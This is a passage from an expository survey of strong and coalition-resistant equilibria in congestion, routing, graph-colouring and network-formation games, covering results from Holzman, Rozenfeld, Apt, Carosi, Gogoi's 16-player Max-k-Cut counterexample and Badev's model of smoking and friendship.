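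The result also assumes that the coalition does not randomise. Suppose two drivers choose between road A, which costs 2 for a lone driver and 4 each for two, and road B, which costs 5 and 6. Both take A, since its cost is lower whatever the other driver does, and no pure outcome gives both a cost below 4. But if they toss a coin to decide who takes B, each has an expected cost of 3.5. The game therefore has no correlated strong equilibrium. In job scheduling, Andelman and colleagues found that if players and coalitions can randomise, no strong equilibrium exists with at least five identical machines and more than three times as many identical jobs.

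If the journey consists of two such stretches in sequence, the drivers can both gain by deviating together without using a coin. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to take A throughout, at a total cost of 8 each. If they take turns, with one using B on the first stretch and the other using B on the second, each has a cost of 5 + 2 = 7. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium, even in pure strategies. It would have one if each driver's cost were only that of her worst stretch, because taking turns would then raise it from 4 to 5.

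Holzman and Law-Yone identified the structure that makes this possible and called it a bad configuration. It consists of two facilities such that one available combination includes both, another includes only the first, and another only the second. In the example, these are the two A roads. If there is no bad configuration, every game with rising costs has a strong equilibrium. Otherwise, some choice of costs and of the combinations open to each player produces a game that has none.

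For road networks, this leads to a condition on the network's shape. A series-parallel network is built from single one-way roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. It is extension-parallel if, whenever two parts are joined end to end, at least one of them is a single road. The two stretches violate this rule because each has two roads. Holzman and Law-Yone proved in 2003 that extension-parallel networks are exactly those that guarantee a strong equilibrium when costs rise with traffic and all players make the same journey. Holzman and Monderer extended this to players with different starting points and destinations, and showed that every Nash equilibrium on such a network is strong.

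### When sharing lowers costs

When players split a fixed price, such as the cost of building a link, each pays less as the number of users grows. If all the players need to make the same journey, a strong equilibrium always exists, because they can all take the route that is cheapest when everyone uses it, and nobody can pay less in any other outcome.

But some Nash equilibria are no longer strong, even when each player chooses only one facility. In an example from Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, two players use a facility that costs 2 and split the cost equally, while another facility costs 1. Each pays 1 and would still pay 1 after moving alone, but if both move, each pays 0.5.

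Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz also give a procedure that finds a strong equilibrium when each player chooses one facility and some facilities are closed to some players. For each facility, the procedure computes the cost per user if every player who can use it does so. It picks the facility where this cost is lowest, assigns every player who can use it, and repeats with the remaining players and facilities. Players assigned in the first round pay the lowest cost in the game, so they will not join a deviation. Given that they stay, players assigned in the second round pay the lowest cost still available, and so on. In these games, every strong equilibrium also withstands coalitions that randomize their deviations jointly.

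A strong equilibrium can again fail to exist when players choose several facilities. In another of their examples, two players must each connect the same two points, and the users of each link share its fixed price. One link is closed to player 1 and another to player 2. If both players use the two links open to everyone, each pays 3. Whatever player 2 does, player 1 pays less by replacing one of these with a private link, and player 2 then pays less by switching to a private link too. They end up paying 4 and 3.5, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

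Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz conclude that, when sharing lowers costs, essentially only games in which each player uses one facility guarantee a strong equilibrium. Holzman and Monderer reach a much more favourable result because they assume that a player's options depend only on where she starts and where she is going, so the rules cannot close roads to particular players.

| Players' journeys | Networks that guarantee a strong equilibrium when costs rise | When costs fall |
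|---|---|---|
| Same start, same destination | extension-parallel | all |
| Same start, any destinations | extension-parallel | series-parallel |
| Any starts, any destinations | extension-parallel | multiextension-parallel |

A multiextension-parallel network relaxes the extension-parallel rule. When two parts are joined end to end, one of them may be several roads side by side instead of a single road. All the conditions in the table are exact, meaning that for any network outside the class, there are costs and journeys for which no strong equilibrium exists.

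### Deviations that help only some members

These theorems all assume that a coalition deviates only if every member gains. If a coalition also deviates when one member gains and none loses, an equilibrium may not exist even in very small games. Andelman and colleagues give the example of three jobs of length 1 on two identical machines. In every Nash equilibrium, two jobs share a machine. If one of them moves, its owner still has a load of 2, while the other owner's load falls from 2 to 1. The sorted list of loads stays at (2, 1), so the lexicographic argument does not rule out this deviation.

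One response is to restrict which coalitions can form. *On Existence of Equilibrium Under Social Coalition Structures* (Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya, 2019) studies games in which every player picks one resource and costs strictly rise with the number of users. It starts from partition equilibrium, in which coalitions are separate groups, and adds three wider structures. Coalitions may be nested, like departments within a university, or made up of neighbours on a line, like the residents of a street. They may also consist of everyone within some distance of a central member. The table shows where an equilibrium always exists.

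| Coalitions that can form | Any resources | Two resources | Identical resources | Two identical resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nested groups | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Neighbours on a line | no | no | yes | yes |
| Circles around a member | no | no | no | no |

In the game with three jobs, suppose the players are arranged in a row and only neighbours can form a coalition. If the two players at the ends share a machine, they cannot deviate as a pair, and the outcome is stable.

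Elliot Anshelevich and co-authors proved that, when the groups that may deviate are separate, some outcome is always both a Nash and a partition equilibrium. Caskurlu and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail when the groups are nested, even if the only group added is the one containing all players.

Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020), in *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*, recover the guarantee for identical resources, even when some players can use only some of them. At least one outcome is then a Nash equilibrium, a partition equilibrium and Pareto efficient. To find such an outcome, they spread the players as evenly as possible over the resources, and among equally even outcomes they choose one that spreads the members of each group as evenly as possible. For example, if two of the three job owners belong to the same group, they should use different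 machines. This ranking of outcomes is not a potential function, because a group can profit from a deviation without moving to a higher-ranked outcome. Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya instead prove directly that no group can profit by leaving a top-ranked outcome.

### Autonomous vehicles at adaptive traffic lights

Human drivers rarely coordinate their routes, so it has not mattered much whether a traffic equilibrium is strong. Vehicles that communicate could change this. In *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong* (October 2025), Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski simulated a small network with a short Route 0 and a longer Route 1 between the same two points. Ten vehicles were autonomous, and either 5 or 13 others had human drivers. At the start everyone took Route 0, which was a Nash equilibrium and minimized total travel time.

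A traffic light divided 40 seconds of green time between Route 0 and Route 1. In the 15-vehicle case that Psarou and colleagues examine most closely, Route 0 normally got 21 seconds and Route 1 got 19. If at least two vehicles used Route 1, its share rose to 31 seconds and Route 0's fell to 9. A vehicle therefore had nothing to gain by switching to Route 1 alone, but vehicles 1 and 5 could both save time by switching together. Vehicle 6 could also save time by joining them.

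| | All on Route 0 | Vehicles 1, 5 and 6 on Route 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 58 s | 52 s |
| Vehicle 5 | 59 s | 52 s |
| Vehicle 6 | 59 s | 57 s |
| Vehicle 0 | 27 s | 77 s |
| Average of the ten autonomous vehicles | 48.3 s | 56.6 s |

Vehicle 0 can then cut its time to 53 seconds by following the others to Route 1. Its trip still takes almost twice as long as at the start, but no autonomous vehicle can gain by switching alone. With the human drivers held to Route 0, Psarou and colleagues classify this outcome as one of two strong equilibria among the 1,024 possible combinations of routes. The autonomous vehicles average 54.4 seconds in this equilibrium, which is slower than in the Nash equilibrium that the coalition abandoned. One human driver would also gain by switching, which would raise the average to 59.9 seconds.

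Psarou and colleagues found 244 settings of the light and the mix of vehicles in which the initial equilibrium was not strong, all of which depend on the adaptive light. They prove that the initial equilibrium is strong with fixed signals. If a coalition moved to Route 1, its last member to drive through would be no slower if she switched alone. Since she could not gain by switching alone, she cannot gain by switching with the coalition. This argument fails with the adaptive light because the light makes Route 1 faster when a second vehicle joins, much as road b improved with more users in Holzman and Monderer's example.

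The study shows that such coalitions are possible but does not estimate how often they would form in real traffic. It assumes that a coalition's organiser knows every vehicle's travel time under every combination of routes, and that the light adjusts overnight to the previous day's traffic. A fleet operator with good simulations might come close to knowing these travel times on a small network, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional vehicle.

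## How large a coalition can be resisted in games on a fixed graph

In many situations, a player is affected only by the choices of particular people, unlike in a congestion game. A customer choosing a phone network may care only about which networks her friends use, and a radio operator may care only about nearby transmitters on the same channel. Game theorists model both as games in which the players are the nodes of a fixed graph and each chooses a colour.

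In a coordination game, a player's payoff is the number of neighbours who choose the same colour as her. In a Max-k-Cut game, it is the number who choose a different colour. The name comes from the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into $k$ groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Since $k$ is the number of colours, $r$ denotes the number of players in a coalition.

### Why all members can gain without raising the total

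A link is successful if it adds to payoffs, which happens when the players at its two ends choose the same colour in a coordination game, or different colours in a Max-k-Cut game. Each successful link gives 1 to the player at each end, so the total payoff is $2W$, where $W$ is the number of successful links. When one player changes colour alone, $W$ changes by exactly as much as her payoff does. $W$ is therefore an exact potential, and any outcome that maximises $W$ is a Nash equilibrium.

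When a coalition $S$ changes colours, a link between a member and an outsider affects the payoff of one member, but a link between two members affects the payoffs of both. Adding up the members' gains therefore counts changes on the boundary once and changes inside the coalition twice. To get the change in $W$, subtract the second count:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i \in S} \Delta u_i - \Delta W_S,$$

where $W_S$ is the number of successful links between members. Payoffs are whole numbers, so if all $r$ members gain, their gains add up to at least $r$. They can do this without raising $W$ only if at least $r$ more of the links among themselves become successful. If $W$ stays the same, the outsiders lose exactly what the members gain.

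Two players can never both gain without raising $W$, because they share at most one link. Their gains add up to at least 2 and the double counting is at most 1, so $W$ rises. An outcome with the largest $W$ is therefore 2-strong. Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues (2015) used this argument in *Coordination Games on Graphs* to prove that coordination games have 2-strong equilibria, and it also covers Max-k-Cut games. The argument fails for three players because they can share three links, so the double counting can be as large as their minimum total gain of 3.

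### A coordination game with no 3-strong equilibrium

In a coordination game, players may have different lists of colours to choose from. Apt and colleagues use this to construct a game with ten players and four colours that has no 3-strong equilibrium. Four players, P, Q, R and S, form a ring in that order. Two more, T and U, are each linked to all four players on the ring but not to each other. Each player on the ring also has one neighbour whose colour is fixed.

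| Player | Available colours | Colour of extra neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1, 2 | 2 |
| R | 2, 3 | 3 |
| S | 3, 4 | 4 |
| T | 1, 3 | none |
| U | 2, 4 | none |

For each colour, exactly three of these six players can choose it, and those three are all neighbours. Suppose P, Q and T choose colour 1, S and U choose 4, and R chooses 3. Then Q, R and U can all gain by switching to colour 2:

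- Q's payoff rises from 2 to 3.
- R's payoff rises from 1 to 2.
- U's payoff rises from 1 to 2.

P, S and T each lose 1, and the game still has seven successful links. The new situation is the same as the old one with every colour moved on by one, so R, S and T can all gain by switching to colour 3. Then S, P and U can switch to 4, and finally P, Q and T can return to 1, which restores the original outcome.

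This cycle alone doesn't rule out a 3-strong equilibrium outside it, so Apt and colleagues check the remaining outcomes and find that in each one, some coalition of at most three players can gain by deviating.

### Graphs that guarantee more

Coordination games withstand larger coalitions when the graph limits how many matches their members can create among themselves. The table gives the conditions Apt and colleagues found, where a forest is a graph without cycles.

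| Condition | Coalitions that some equilibrium withstands |
|---|---|
| None | up to 2 players |
| No two cycles share a link | up to the length of the shortest cycle |
| Each connected part has at most one cycle | all |
| The whole game has at most two colours | all |
| For each colour, the players who can choose it form a forest | all |
| For each colour, the players who can choose it form one or more separate complete graphs | all |

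The condition on forests works because a forest has fewer links than nodes. Members who switch to the same colour therefore create fewer new matches among themselves than there are members in that group. The whole coalition creates fewer than $r$ such matches, so $W$ must rise. If each connected part has one cycle, $W$ can stay the same, but only when a whole cycle changes to a single colour. The number of single-coloured cycles then serves as a tie-breaker. For complete graphs, the proof uses a sorted list of payoffs, similar to the sorted list of loads in job scheduling.

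For the second row, the introduction to *Coordination Games on Graphs* claims a strong equilibrium, but the theorem covers only coalitions no larger than the shortest cycle. It therefore guarantees a 3-strong equilibrium.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if some colour is available to every player, everyone choosing it is a strong equilibrium on any graph, because each player matches all her neighbours.

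Equilibria can also disappear at a coalition size greater than three. Apt and colleagues describe an eight-player game that has a 4-strong equilibrium but no 5-strong one. They leave open which other sizes are possible.

Even the guarantee for pairs depends on details of the model. If links have different weights, a coordination game may have no 2-strong equilibrium, since two players may both gain slightly by coordinating on a heavily weighted link. The guarantee also fails for super strong equilibrium. Suppose three players are in a line, where the first can choose only red, the last only blue, and the middle one either. Whichever colour the middle player chooses, she can switch to benefit the other neighbour without lowering her own payoff.

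### Max-k-Cut games with two colours or with weights

In a Max-k-Cut game, every player can choose any of the $k$ colours. A link whose ends have the same colour is a conflict, and each player wants to be in as few conflicts as possible. A colouring is optimal if it has the fewest conflicts overall, and therefore the largest total payoff. Most of the research is about how large a coalition every optimal colouring can withstand.

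With two colours, a coalition of any size can be resisted. Every member who deviates must switch to the other colour, so two members share a colour afterwards exactly when they did before. Links inside the coalition therefore add nothing to the double counting, and $W$ rises by the sum of the members' gains. Gourvès and Monnot proved this in 2009, including for weighted graphs, where a player's payoff is the total weight of her links to players of other colours.

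With three or more colours, they found that optimal colourings of weighted graphs always withstand coalitions of three but may fail against four. (If the number of colours is at least the number of players minus two, optimal colourings withstand coalitions of every size.)

*Coalition Resilient Outcomes in Max k-Cut Games* (Carosi, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2018) describes a weighted graph on which four players deviate together and all gain a little. They then return to their old colours one at a time, each gaining by the move, until the original colouring is restored. Because these moves form a cycle, weighted Max-k-Cut games have no generalized strong potential, even if a coalition can deviate only when no smaller group within it could.

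### Unweighted graphs: from 5 to 7

When every link has the same weight, Carosi and colleagues showed that optimal colourings withstand coalitions of up to five. They conjectured that optimal colourings withstand coalitions of every size. Garuglieri, Madeo and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Coloring Strategies for the Max k-Cut Game*, raised the limit to seven. Both limits follow from a count of the conflicts that a coalition could remove among its own members:

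1. An optimal colouring is a Nash equilibrium, so no member can gain by moving alone. Each member must therefore move to a colour that some other member is leaving.
2. If the members start with $c$ colours between them, those who share a colour can spread over only $c - 1$ others.
3. With seven members, the most conflicts disappear when five share one colour and the other two have one colour each. The five can only split three and two, which removes at most $3 \times 2 = 6$ conflicts.
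4. Six is less than seven, so $W$ rises if all seven members gain. This is impossible, because $W$ was already at its maximum.

In a coalition of eight, six members can share a colour and split into two groups of three, which could remove nine conflicts. The counting argument no longer rules out a profitable deviation, though one may not exist. Garuglieri and colleagues also tested the conjecture on 20 random graphs with 15 players each and found no coalition that could profitably leave an optimal colouring.

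Some graphs allow stronger guarantees. Carosi and colleagues proved three:

- If no player has more than $2k - 1$ neighbours, optimal colourings withstand all coalitions. At least one colour appears at most once among each player's neighbours, so in a Nash equilibrium nobody has more than one conflict. A coalition of $r$ players then has at most $r/2$ conflicts to remove.
- If the shortest cycle has length $g$, optimal colourings withstand coalitions of up to $2g - 3$ players.
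- On any unweighted graph, optimal colourings withstand coalitions of any size whose members are all neighbours of one another.

They also warned that the conjecture might be hard to prove. In one example, 12 players leave a Nash equilibrium and all gain, but $W$ falls by 3. Six of these players are all neighbours of one another and start in the same colour, then move to six different colours. This removes 15 conflicts among them, while the coalition's total gain is only 12.

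Two later papers nevertheless announced a proof. *A Game Theory Proof of Optimal Colorings Resilience to Strong Deviations* (Madeo, Mocenni and colleagues, 2022) claims the full conjecture in its abstract but proves much less. It rules out coalitions whose members all start with the same colour, as step 1 above already does. It also shows that the players with at least one conflict cannot all deviate together if there are fewer conflicts than such players. According to the conclusion, work on the general case is still under way.

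*Symbiosis as a systemic catalyst and the impossibility of coalitions* (Palma, Rizzo and Mocenni, June 2026) presented a proof of the conjecture for coalitions of every size. *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* (Gogoi, October 2026) disproved it for every $k \ge 3$.

### The 16-player counterexample

Gogoi developed the counterexample in dialogue with the AI model GPT-6 Astra and then verified the proofs independently. The graph has $16 + 25k$ nodes, or 91 with three colours. Sixteen of them, called the core, form the deviating coalition. The others, called the anchors, keep their colours and bear the losses.

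The core consists of four groups, A, B, C and D, with four players each. Number the players in each group from 1 to 4. There are no links within a group, and the links between groups are as follows:

- Every player in A has a link to every player in D.
- Each player in B has links to the three players in A, and the three in D, whose numbers differ from hers.
- Each player in C has a link to the player in A with the same number.
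- Each player in C also has links to two players in B. Players 1 and 2 in C are both linked to players 1 and 2 in B, and players 3 and 4 in C to players 3 and 4 in B.

The anchors form $k$ sets of 25, called $R_1, \dots, R_k$. Each anchor is linked to every anchor in the other sets but to none in its own. Every anchor in $R_j$ has colour $j$, so a core player with six neighbours in $R_2$ would have at least six conflicts if she chose colour 2. The table shows how many neighbours each core player has in the first three sets. Each core player also has six neighbours in every further set, so colours beyond the third are never attractive.

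| Group | Neighbours in R₁ | In R₂ | In R₃ | Colour before and after | Conflicts per player before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 3 |

At the start, A and D both have colour 1, so each player in A conflicts with all four players in D. After the move, A and D have different colours, and each player in A conflicts with three anchors instead. Every member of the coalition has one fewer conflict and so gains exactly 1.

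The total number of conflicts is 24 both before and after the move. Before it, there are 16 between A and D, 4 between B and $R_2$, and 4 between C and $R_3$. After it, there are 12 between A and $R_3$ and 12 between D and $R_2$. The coalition has replaced 16 conflicts between two members with 16 between a member and an anchor. Since each conflict hurts both players involved, the members gain 16 in total and the anchors lose 16.

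### Why no colouring has fewer than 24 conflicts

The example disproves the conjecture only if the starting colouring is optimal. Gogoi gives a three-stage proof that it is, assuming for contradiction that some colouring has fewer than 24 conflicts.

First, each anchor set must have a single colour, different from the colours of the other sets. A conflict between anchors involves at most one node from any set. With fewer than 24 conflicts, each set of 25 therefore contains an anchor that has no conflict with any other anchor. Picking one such anchor from each set gives $k$ anchors that are all neighbours, so they have $k$ different colours. Every other anchor in $R_j$ is a neighbour of all the picked anchors except the one in $R_j$, so it must have the same colour as that one. We can then number the colours so that $R_j$ has colour $j$.

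Second, each core player can be limited to the two colours the table gives her. Any other colour causes at least six conflicts with anchors. No core neighbour can have both colours, so her conflicts under the two colours add up to at most the number of her core neighbours plus the relevant anchors. For a player in A this is $8 + 3 = 11$, so one of the two colours causes at most five conflicts. The bound is four for B, two for C and five for D. Switching from any other colour to the better of the two therefore reduces her number of conflicts.

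Third, we count the remaining conflicts. Let $x$ be the number of players in A with colour 1, $y$ the number in B with colour 1, and $z$ the number of positions from 1 to 4 at which both the A player and the B player have colour 1.

- Links between A and B, and from these groups to anchors, contribute $xy - z + 3(4-x) + (4-y)$ conflicts.
- Links from C contribute at least $2(4-y) - (x-z)$.
- Each player in D can choose the better of her two colours. Together they contribute at least $y\min(x+y-1,\ 7-y) + (4-y)\min(x+y,\ 6-y)$.

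When these are added, $z$ cancels out. Since $x$ and $y$ each run from 0 to 4, there are 25 cases to check, and the total is never below 24. The starting colouring ($x = 4, y = 0$) and the colouring after the move ($x = 0, y = 4$) both give 24, so both are optimal.

### Where the June proof fails

Palma and colleagues use the same correction for double counting. Their proof then relies on a lemma that when every member of a coalition gains by leaving a Nash equilibrium, the number of conflicts among the members falls by less than the number of members. If this were true, $W$ would always rise and no coalition could leave an optimal colouring. The lemma fails in the counterexample, where 16 members remove 16 conflicts. It had already failed in the 12-player example from 2018, where the members remove 15.

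Palma and colleagues begin the proof of the lemma by correctly noting that if $r$ players have at least $r$ conflicts among them, some of these conflicts form a cycle of players with the same colour. They then argue that the players on such a cycle cannot all gain, but this step contains two errors.

One is a reversed inequality. In a Nash equilibrium, a player has at least as many neighbours of every other colour as of her own, since otherwise she would switch to that colour, but in the proof she has at most as many.

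The other error is the claim that at least one player on the cycle ends up with as many conflicts as before, however the players on it change colours. The proof contains no valid argument for this, and it does not cover the case where other members of the coalition vacate the colours that these players need. In Gogoi's graph, two players from A and two from D form such a cycle in colour 1. C vacates colour 3 for the players from A, and B vacates colour 2 for those from D. Each of the four players on the cycle then goes from four conflicts to three.

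Palma and colleagues also searched by computer for joint deviations from Nash equilibria that lower the total payoff of players who could have moved but did not. They checked all connected graphs with four or five players and random graphs with six to eight, using three or four colours, and found no such deviations. These graphs are too small to contain either known counterexample.

One of their applications is a network of 28 pollinator species in the Chilean Andes, in which species that visit the same plants are neighbours. They report an optimal colouring with five conflicts and call it a strong equilibrium. This is correct if the colouring is optimal, even though the proof is faulty. A coalition would need at least as many conflicts as members, so it could have at most five members. Optimal colourings resist coalitions that small. They also suggest more generally that an optimal division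 of tasks among AI agents is safe from manipulation by coordinated groups, but this is wrong for large groups.

### Coalitions of 8 to 15 players

Optimal colourings of unweighted graphs always withstand coalitions of up to 7 players and sometimes fail against 16. For sizes in between, there is neither a proof nor a counterexample. Gogoi does not claim that 16 is the smallest coalition size at which they can fail.

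The 91-node graph cannot settle the matter, because its starting colouring withstands every coalition of up to 15. No core player would move to a colour outside the table, since this would give her at least six conflicts and nobody has more than four. The anchors won't move either, because each would have more than 20 conflicts with other anchors. The remaining moves all depend on one another:

- A player in A needs her neighbour in C to leave colour 3.
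- A player in C needs her two neighbours in B to leave colour 2.
- A player in B needs three players in A and three in D to leave colour 1.
- A player in D needs three players in B to leave colour 2.

If we start with any one player and add everyone she needs, then everyone they need, and so on, we eventually include all 16 players. A counterexample with a smaller coalition would therefore require a different graph.

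It is also unknown whether every unweighted graph has a strong equilibrium, optimal or not. The conjecture would have guaranteed one. Gogoi leaves this question open even for the graph in the counterexample, but that graph does have a strong equilibrium, namely the colouring to which the coalition moves. This colouring is optimal, so a deviating coalition of $r$ players would need at least $r$ conflicts among its members. The anchors still have no reason to move, so the coalition could contain only core players, and no two of them are in conflict any longer.

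This doesn't show that players always reach a strong equilibrium if coalitions keep deviating whenever all their members can gain. In the 12-player example, such a deviation lowers $W$, so $W$ can't be used to prove that the deviations eventually stop. Some other function might work, but for unweighted graphs nobody has found one or shown that none exists.

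## Equilibria indexed by the number of links a player may change

In coordination and Max-k-Cut games, the graph is fixed. When players choose their own links, one player can make a large change alone, such as dropping one set of friends for another. Badev's model of smoking and friendship limits such changes by letting a student simultaneously reconsider her own behaviour and her links with $k-1$ others. This $k$ is different from the number of colours and the size of a coalition.

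### Payoffs from smoking and friendship

As before, $a_i$ is 1 if student $i$ smokes and 0 if not, and $g_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are friends. Let $d_i$ be the number of $i$'s friends. Badev gives student $i$ the payoff

$$u_i = a_i v_i + \phi\, a_i \sum_{j \neq i} a_j + \sum_j g_{ij}\, m_{ij} + q \sum_{j<l} g_{ij}g_{jl}g_{li} - \psi\Big(\tfrac12 d_i(d_i+1) + \sum_j g_{ij} d_j\Big),$$

where $m_{ij}$ equals $w_{ij} + \phi_S$ if both students smoke, $w_{ij} + \phi_N$ if neither does, and just $w_{ij}$ if only one does. The terms have the following meanings:

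- $v_i$ is the value of smoking to her, which depends on things like the price of cigarettes and whether anyone at home smokes.
- $\phi$ is the effect of each other smoker in the school.
- $w_{ij}$ is the basic value of a friendship, which depends on whether the two students have the same sex, grade and race.
- $\phi_S$ is the benefit of a friendship between two smokers, and $\phi_N$ the benefit of one between two non-smokers.
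- $q$ is the value of having two friends who are also friends with each other.
- $\psi$ sets the cost of friendships, which rises with her own number of friends and with theirs.

A link between $i$ and $j$ is therefore worth

$$m_{ij} + q \cdot (\text{number of friends in common}) - \psi(d_i + d_j)$$

to student $i$, counting the link itself in both $d_i$ and $d_j$. Badev assumes that $w_{ij} = w_{ji}$, so this expression stays the same when $i$ and $j$ trade places. Every friendship is then worth exactly as much to one friend as to the other. Badev's main results depend on this assumption.

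### What the condition allows

An outcome is a k-stable network equilibrium if no student can gain by changing her behaviour and any of her links with $k-1$ others. She can cut a link without the other student's consent. If she adds or keeps one of these links, it must be worth at least zero to the other student in the new outcome. The other students keep their behaviour and their links with one another.

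The need for consent never stops the player from making her best choice. She would drop any link worth less than zero to her, and any link worth at least zero to her is worth the same to her friend, who therefore has no reason to refuse it.

Since only one student moves, an outcome can be stable for every $k$ even if two students could both gain by deviating together. Suppose two friends both smoke. Smoking lowers each one's payoff by 0.5, behaving alike raises it by 3, and the friendship lowers it by 2, so each gets 0.5. One who quits alone gets −2 if she keeps the friendship and 0 if she ends it. But if both quit, each gets 1. The outcome is therefore stable for $k = 2$, the largest value possible with two players, but not 2-strong.

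Badev (2017), in *Discrete Games in Endogenous Networks*, called the condition "k-player Nash stability". It required that in every set of $k$ students, each student's behaviour and links within the set were a best reply to what the others were doing. This earlier name was even easier to misread, because the condition checks only one student's changes at a time. Links in that version were one-sided, so a student could nominate a friend without that person's consent.

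### Three students

Badev illustrates the effect of $k$ with three students. Player 2 always smokes and player 3 never does, because their own tastes outweigh everything else. Player 1 loses 0.5 by smoking. Friends who behave alike get 3 each from the friendship, $\psi$ is 1, and all other terms are zero. A friendship between two students with no other friends carries a penalty of 2 for each of them. Player 1's payoffs are as follows if players 2 and 3 are not friends.

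| Player 1's friends | She smokes | She abstains |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | 0 |
| player 2, who smokes | 0.5 | −2 |
| player 3, who abstains | −2.5 | 1 |
| both | −2.5 | −2 |

Suppose player 1 smokes and is friends with player 2. At $k = 2$ she can change her behaviour and one link, which leaves her friends with neither player 2 nor player 3, or with both. The best she can get is 0, less than her current 0.5. At $k = 3$ she can quit smoking, drop player 2 and befriend player 3 at once, which raises her payoff to 1. Player 3 agrees because she gains 1 too.

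Abstaining with player 3 gives player 1 the highest payoff in the table, so this outcome is stable at both values of $k$. There are thus two equilibria at $k = 2$ and one at $k = 3$. (Badev's text swaps the two friends' labels, so the abstainer ends up with the smoker.)

Both outcomes are stable at $k = 2$ whenever player 1's own payoff from smoking is between −1 and 1. In general, the limits are plus and minus the difference between the peer benefit and $2\psi$, so a larger peer benefit makes it easier for a student to get stuck with the wrong friend. At $k = 3$, only the sign of player 1's own payoff from smoking matters.

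### Why an equilibrium exists for every k

The game has an exact potential, which counts each friendship's benefit once instead of once for each friend:

$$P = \sum_i a_i v_i + \phi \sum_{i<j} a_i a_j + \sum_{i<j} g_{ij}\, m_{ij} + q \sum_{i<j<l} g_{ij}g_{jl}g_{li} - \psi \sum_i \tfrac12 d_i(d_i+1).$$

Badev's printed formula omits the last term, but the proof needs it.

When a student changes her behaviour or one of her links, her payoff and $P$ change by the same amount. A larger deviation is a series of such changes by the same student, so it also changes her payoff and $P$ by the same amount. An outcome is therefore k-stable exactly when no student can raise $P$ by changing her behaviour and up to $k-1$ links. The outcome with the highest $P$ is k-stable for every $k$.

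Raising $k$ gives each student more options and removes none, so every $(k+1)$-stable outcome is also $k$-stable. The set of equilibria therefore shrinks or stays the same as $k$ grows.

At $k = 2$, every equilibrium network is pairwise stable. A student can cut any one link, so in equilibrium no link makes her worse off. There also cannot be two unlinked students who would both accept a link and at least one of whom would gain from it, because the one who gained could add it. The converse is not true, because a student may change her behaviour and a link together. In the example without player 3, suppose player 1 abstains and has no friends. She would lose by starting to smoke or befriending player 2 if she did either alone, but she gains 0.5 by doing both. The outcome is therefore not 2-stable, even though the network is pairwise stable and nobody gains from a change of behaviour alone.

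At $k = n$, every equilibrium network is also a pairwise-Nash network. *Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation* (Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç, 2008) defines this as a pairwise stable network in which no player gains by cutting any number of her links at once. Equilibrium at $k = n$ rules out such gains because a player can change all her links. Sadler and Golub (2021), in *Games on Endogenous Networks*, describe Badev's equilibria as a bridge between pairwise stability and pairwise Nash stability. Their version of pairwise Nash stability also lets a player change her behaviour while cutting links.

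The outcome in which player 1 smokes with player 2 is pairwise Nash stable. If she quits and cuts the link, she gets 0, and if she keeps smoking and befriends player 3, both of them lose 3 from the new link. But the outcome is not 3-stable, because Badev's definition allows her to replace one friend with another and change her behaviour in the same move.

Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç also found when checking single links is enough to rule out larger cuts. Let $M_i(L)$ be what player $i$ would lose by cutting a set $L$ of her links together, and $M_i(j)$ what she would lose by cutting only her link with $j$. Pairwise stable and pairwise-Nash networks coincide exactly when, for some $\alpha \ge 0$, every pairwise stable network satisfies

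$$M_i(L) \ge \alpha \sum_{j \in L} M_i(j)$$

for every player and every set of her links. In a pairwise stable network no single link is worth less than zero, so the right-hand side cannot be negative and cutting several links cannot help. The condition fails in the earlier example of a player whose two links are valuable only together, since she would lose by cutting either one but gain by cutting both.

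This condition doesn't remove the difference between $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ in the smoking example. Player 1 has only one link to cut there, and she needs to be allowed to change two links at once.

### Adjustment and the long run

Badev also describes how students might reach an equilibrium. In each period a random student meets $k-1$ random others. She chooses her behaviour and her links with them to maximise her current payoff, without trying to predict how anyone will respond. Each choice raises $P$ or leaves it unchanged. Apart from ties, the process reaches a k-stable outcome with probability one and stays there.

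Which equilibrium the students reach depends on who happens to meet whom. To get a single prediction, Badev adds a random shock to the payoff from each outcome. The shock belongs to the outcome and not to a particular student, so two friends still value their link equally. With shocks from the Gumbel distribution, a student who can reach a set $R$ of outcomes chooses outcome $S'$ with probability

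$$\frac{e^{u_i(S')/\beta}}{\sum_{T \in R} e^{u_i(T)/\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures the size of the shocks. The process now never settles, but the share of time it spends at each outcome $S$ approaches

$$\pi(S) = \frac{e^{P(S)/\beta}}{\sum_{T} e^{P(T)/\beta}},$$

with the sum taken over all outcomes. The argument has three steps:

1. Within $R$, the student's payoff and $P$ differ only by a constant, so $P$ can replace $u_i$ in her choice probabilities.
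2. The student could reach the same set $R$ from $S'$ as from $S$. The chance of being at $S$ and moving to $S'$ is then proportional to $e^{P(S)/\beta}\, e^{P(S')/\beta}$, which is unchanged if $S$ and $S'$ trade places.
3. Moves from $S$ to $S'$ are therefore as frequent as moves back, and the distribution $\pi$ reproduces itself.

Nothing in these steps depends on $k$, so the long-run distribution is the same for every $k$, provided that the chance of a meeting does not depend on the students' current behaviour or links. In the three-student example, $P$ is 0.5 higher when player 1 abstains with player 3 than when she smokes with player 2. With $\beta = 1$, the process spends $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as long at the first outcome as at the second, even at $k = 2$, where both are equilibria.

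This makes estimation easier, because a researcher does not need to know $k$. It also means that a single snapshot of a school, if it comes from the long-run distribution, contains no information about $k$. Badev's estimates therefore cannot show whether students reconsider one friendship at a time or all of them at once.

### Faster convergence or cheaper steps

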